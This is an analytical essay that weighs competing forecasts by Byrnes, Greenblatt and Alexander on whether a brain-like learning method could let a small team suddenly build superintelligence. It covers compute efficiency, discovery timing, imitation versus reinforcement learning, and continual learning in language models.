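The estimate of 30 person-years also assumes that developers would not need to find a long series of small improvements. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes an older debate about this. One school holds that researchers working on a machine-learning task quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. The other holds that thousands more person-years of work will uncover many improvements that together make the method orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes leans towards the first school, partly because he estimates that the core learning algorithm of language models has improved less than tenfold since 2018.

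*Foom & Doom 1*, in a note added in July 2026, argues that any long tail of improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and compute, and that a brain-like method would need little of either.

Image recognition is a difficult case for this argument. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in about seven years. Neither better data nor enormous training runs can explain that gain, because the networks trained on the same pictures and were small by today's standards. Byrnes concedes that studies of image recognition might point the other way, and says he did not check them. If a brain-like method followed the same path, its first working version would be far from its best, and reaching that best would take years.

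### Greenblatt's slower climb

Greenblatt replies to Byrnes that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. So he expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also doesn't think a simple core makes for quick development. He thinks 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models took many years.

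Another commenter supports him by arguing that evolution only keeps changes that help immediately, so each component of the human brain must have been useful when it appeared. If the brain contains, say, 20 important innovations, researchers who have found only some of them should already have a useful but limited system. A third commenter objected that researchers may find the pieces in a different order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked.

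Greenblatt also questions the lesson Byrnes draws from AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from ordinary to champion level. He estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute raised its skill by two to four standard deviations of human playing skill. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would then take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For general AI at the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same gain would take about 38,000 times more compute.

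How much this would slow a developer depends on how much compute the first skilled system needs. If it needs ten chips for two weeks, as Byrnes expects, 300 times more compute means 3,000 chips for two weeks, or about $3 million at $3 per chip-hour. Even the 38,000-fold increase would cost around $400 million, which the largest companies could afford. But the far less efficient first system that Greenblatt imagines would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. An increase of 300 times would bring that to nearly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, and developers would need years of better methods and larger data centres to reach it. Greenblatt and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how efficient the first useful version would be.

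Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether human text could make an immature version of the new method useful sooner. Byrnes thinks a system that relied on imitation would end up no better than a language model. He accepts that it helps to predict what another person would say, but distinguishes this from a reflex to say it oneself. Greenblatt answers that it doesn't matter what this is called as long as human data helps an early version. Byrnes also compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that the analogy supports his own forecast, since it implies that language models will first automate much of human work and that a new method will then overtake them using vast amounts of compute.

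There is good evidence that compute drives progress among language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Away from the frontier, developers' own techniques and shared algorithmic progress mattered more. But these developers all used broadly similar methods, so the result can't show how much compute a very different method would need. The result is also consistent with Byrnes's view that language-model developers use compute to make up for an algorithm they don't have.

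### What Greenblatt's probabilities cover

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the sudden scenario. In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger, better-resourced group has created powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of government rules. He calls 3% his own current view and says that in a formal forecast he would probably go slightly higher, out of deference to people who disagree with him.

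Greenblatt's 3% applies only to the fastest version of the scenario, and he gave no figure for slower ones, so it is not his probability that Byrnes is right. A team of 15 that needed 18 months would fit Byrnes's forecast but miss Greenblatt's two-week limit, and a team with 100 chips would fit the forecast but exceed Greenblatt's hardware limit. Byrnes's central guess of ten H100s is within that limit, so the two men differ sharply over the fastest version.

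His second estimate covers any sudden jump in AI capabilities equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, whoever makes it. He puts the chance at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, but warns that this number may mean little if current methods have limits that more compute can't overcome.

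A 400-fold increase in effective compute over two years is 20-fold a year, and it includes larger training budgets as well as better methods. If a brain-like method had a 400-fold lead in efficiency, it would keep some of that lead for about five and a half years, assuming language models improved threefold a year and both sides had equal budgets. If its budget stayed fixed while effective compute for language models grew 20-fold a year, language models would catch up in two years.

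Greenblatt thinks recent history is mild evidence against the theory that a small team will suddenly succeed. That theory made almost no prediction about investment in earlier AI systems, while theories of gradual progress correctly predicted a lot of it. He treats this as evidence of about two to one against the small-team theory, which would lower a 10% probability to about 5% and a 90% probability to about 82%.

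He doesn't rule out a new method. If general AI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that language models and their extensions will have been the main route to fully automating AI research. He says he could change his mind, but he finds it hard to imagine going below 30% or above 90%.

### Alexander's switch after a stall

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that laboratories won't risk a new method while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes where language models stopped. He therefore thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can sustain it.

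He expects little delay between discovery and use. About five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to repeat. A laboratory that adopted a new method in 2030 could almost immediately give it enough compute for a model the size of a human brain.

The history of earlier challengers supports only part of this argument. Recurrent networks were still setting records in 2016 and 2017, just before the Transformer displaced them, and developers adopted hybrid designs while ordinary Transformers were still improving. Both changes fitted easily into the existing way of training networks, so companies might well wait longer before adopting a new learning rule. They might also fail to recognise the right proposal, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can lose every small test.

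Progress before ChatGPT also involved more than scaling. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he dates to 2022 and which helped turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Large clusters would help a new method advance faster, but its developers might still need to make similar discoveries.

If laboratories do wait for a stall, the new method would have a better chance in the race. Language models would by then have almost stopped improving at the frontier, so g would be low while the new method matured, and it could keep most of its initial lead. The companies that own the language models would also own the new method and move their chips and engineers to it, so it would no longer be limited to a small budget.

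Alexander and Byrnes disagree about whether a brain-like learning method would need the large laboratories. If ten chips are enough, an outside group could succeed while language models are still improving, and the new method would have no particular reason to start at the level of those models. Alexander and Greenblatt both expect a new method to use large clusters, but Greenblatt thinks developers could combine an early version with language models before any stall in progress. He also considers a sudden jump possible, while Alexander thinks progress will most likely continue at the same rate.

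### Forecasting the next discovery from past gaps

Alexander bases his dates on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. He expects an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in 16 years. He gives the first a 25% chance of arriving within three years and the second a 25% chance of arriving within five.

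A simple version of the rule reproduces these numbers. If a years have passed since the last discovery, the chance of waiting at least t more years is:

**P = a / (a + t)**

When *a* is 9, there is a 75% chance that the discovery takes at least three more years, a 50% chance that it takes at least nine, and a 25% chance that it takes at least 27. The middle half of the distribution therefore runs from 2029 to 2053, almost the same as Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050.

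The rule's reliability depends on the choice of when to start counting. It assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two discoveries and that the forecaster has no other useful information. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after the date Alexander gives for the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next landmark around 1985. Alexander's list dates it to 2010. The formula gives about a 21% chance of waiting that long, so this one case doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how unreliable the central estimate is.

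The choice of discoveries matters just as much. Alexander lists chain-of-thought reasoning as a landmark of 2024, and counting from there gives a median wait of only two years. Researchers have tried unsuccessfully to explain the cortex for 50 years, and counting from the start of those attempts gives a median wait of another 50 years, with a 25% chance of success within about 17. That estimate may be more relevant to a brain-like method, because past advances in deep learning are weak evidence of when neuroscientists will understand the cortex.

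Alexander considers Lindy's Law an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly help them. Easier discoveries may run out as a field grows, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this. Both effects are plausible, but neither helps decide where to start counting.

### Whether language models have a ceiling

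Byrnes states flatly in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach superintelligence, without arguing for it there. His example of something they can't do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He gives some of his reasons in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), which compares what models learn by imitation with what they learn by reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

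In Byrnes's made-up example, a model with random parameters has practically no chance of completing a task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Reinforcement learning makes the model useful, but it doubles the chance of success only about ten times, compared with 322 times for imitation. He also estimates that if half the training compute went to reinforcement learning, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

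Early studies partly support Byrnes. In one, given about a thousand tries, models without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as models with it. Another team claimed that reinforcement learning let models solve problems they had previously failed no matter how often they tried. Byrnes suspects that many of these problems simply took many steps. A model with a 10% chance of getting each of 20 steps right would essentially never finish, while one with a 95% chance would finish about 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. He warns that all these studies used models that are now out of date.

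Commenters replied that information is a poor measure of importance. A fact about a local bakery and a better way of reasoning may contain the same amount of information, but only the better reasoning matters much for general ability. Byrnes largely accepts this. His argument explains where current abilities came from better than it sets a limit on future ones. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, in training runs of 72 hours. But Go has clear rules and unlimited practice games, which most real work lacks. Byrnes says it is still unclear whether checkable rewards alone could take language models far beyond human ideas.

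### Results up to late 2026

Language models have continued to improve since Byrnes made his prediction. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had topped its capabilities index with a score of 166. The model led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. These results don't contradict Byrnes, who expects language models to do best where there is plenty of human work to imitate and an automatic way to check the answers, as there is in mathematics. And a benchmark whose designers already know the answers can't show whether a model can go beyond human knowledge.

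New mathematical results are a better test. Byrnes discusses recent ones on the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, and accepts that mathematicians learned something from them. But he thinks experts can understand such results quickly using concepts they already have. He contrasts this with the roughly 200 years mathematicians spent developing number theory up to the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. To meet this standard, a language model would have to create a body of ideas that would take experts years to learn.

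Very few individual mathematicians would meet that standard either. One commenter pointed out that human discoveries also mostly rearrange familiar ideas around a small new insight. Byrnes answers that he is comparing one training run with the work of a whole community, a comparison that can also be made for AlphaZero. This is a fair test of whether language models can replace human science, but a model could fail it and still do most of the research that people do now. If so, there would be few tasks that only a brain-like method could do.

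Reports of AI improving algorithms are also hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, finds it difficult to judge how much AI contributed relative to human effort in cases such as AlphaEvolve and AI-assisted entries in the NanoGPT speedrun. It also warns that people mostly report successes. A few impressive discoveries therefore can't show how much AI has sped up research overall.

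Byrnes admits he has trouble turning his claim into concrete predictions. He is confident that language models could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but no result in the next few years is likely to test that. His example of the billion-dollar company is more useful, because it could happen soon if he is wrong.

The most relevant gap may be continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. People do this all their lives. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that deployed language models have fixed parameters and learn nothing from their conversations with users. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitation, and that the learning would have to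 come from a program that keeps collecting data and updating the parameters. His argument doesn't address whether developers could turn the later stages of a language model's training into such a program, though he says he believes they can't.

Researchers are already trying to build language models that learn continually. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task together with an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, so that it can use what the demonstration taught without needing to see it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that simpler methods may be enough, and that better use of written notes and long contexts should make something like continual learning quite useful during 2026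 and 2027. It also reports that notes can mislead a model, as when the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples where it was irrelevant.

People inside Anthropic have been more optimistic than Byrnes. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, quotes Amodei as seeing some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. However, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026) still treated continual learning as an open question, and noted that the field mostly treats it as a problem of managing the model's context.

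A working solution would reduce the advantage of Byrnes's brain-like method more than another year of efficiency gains would, because language models would gain much of the ability that he expects to set the method apart. The method's lead on unfamiliar tasks would then be an ordinary difference in efficiency, which would shrink each year as language models improved.
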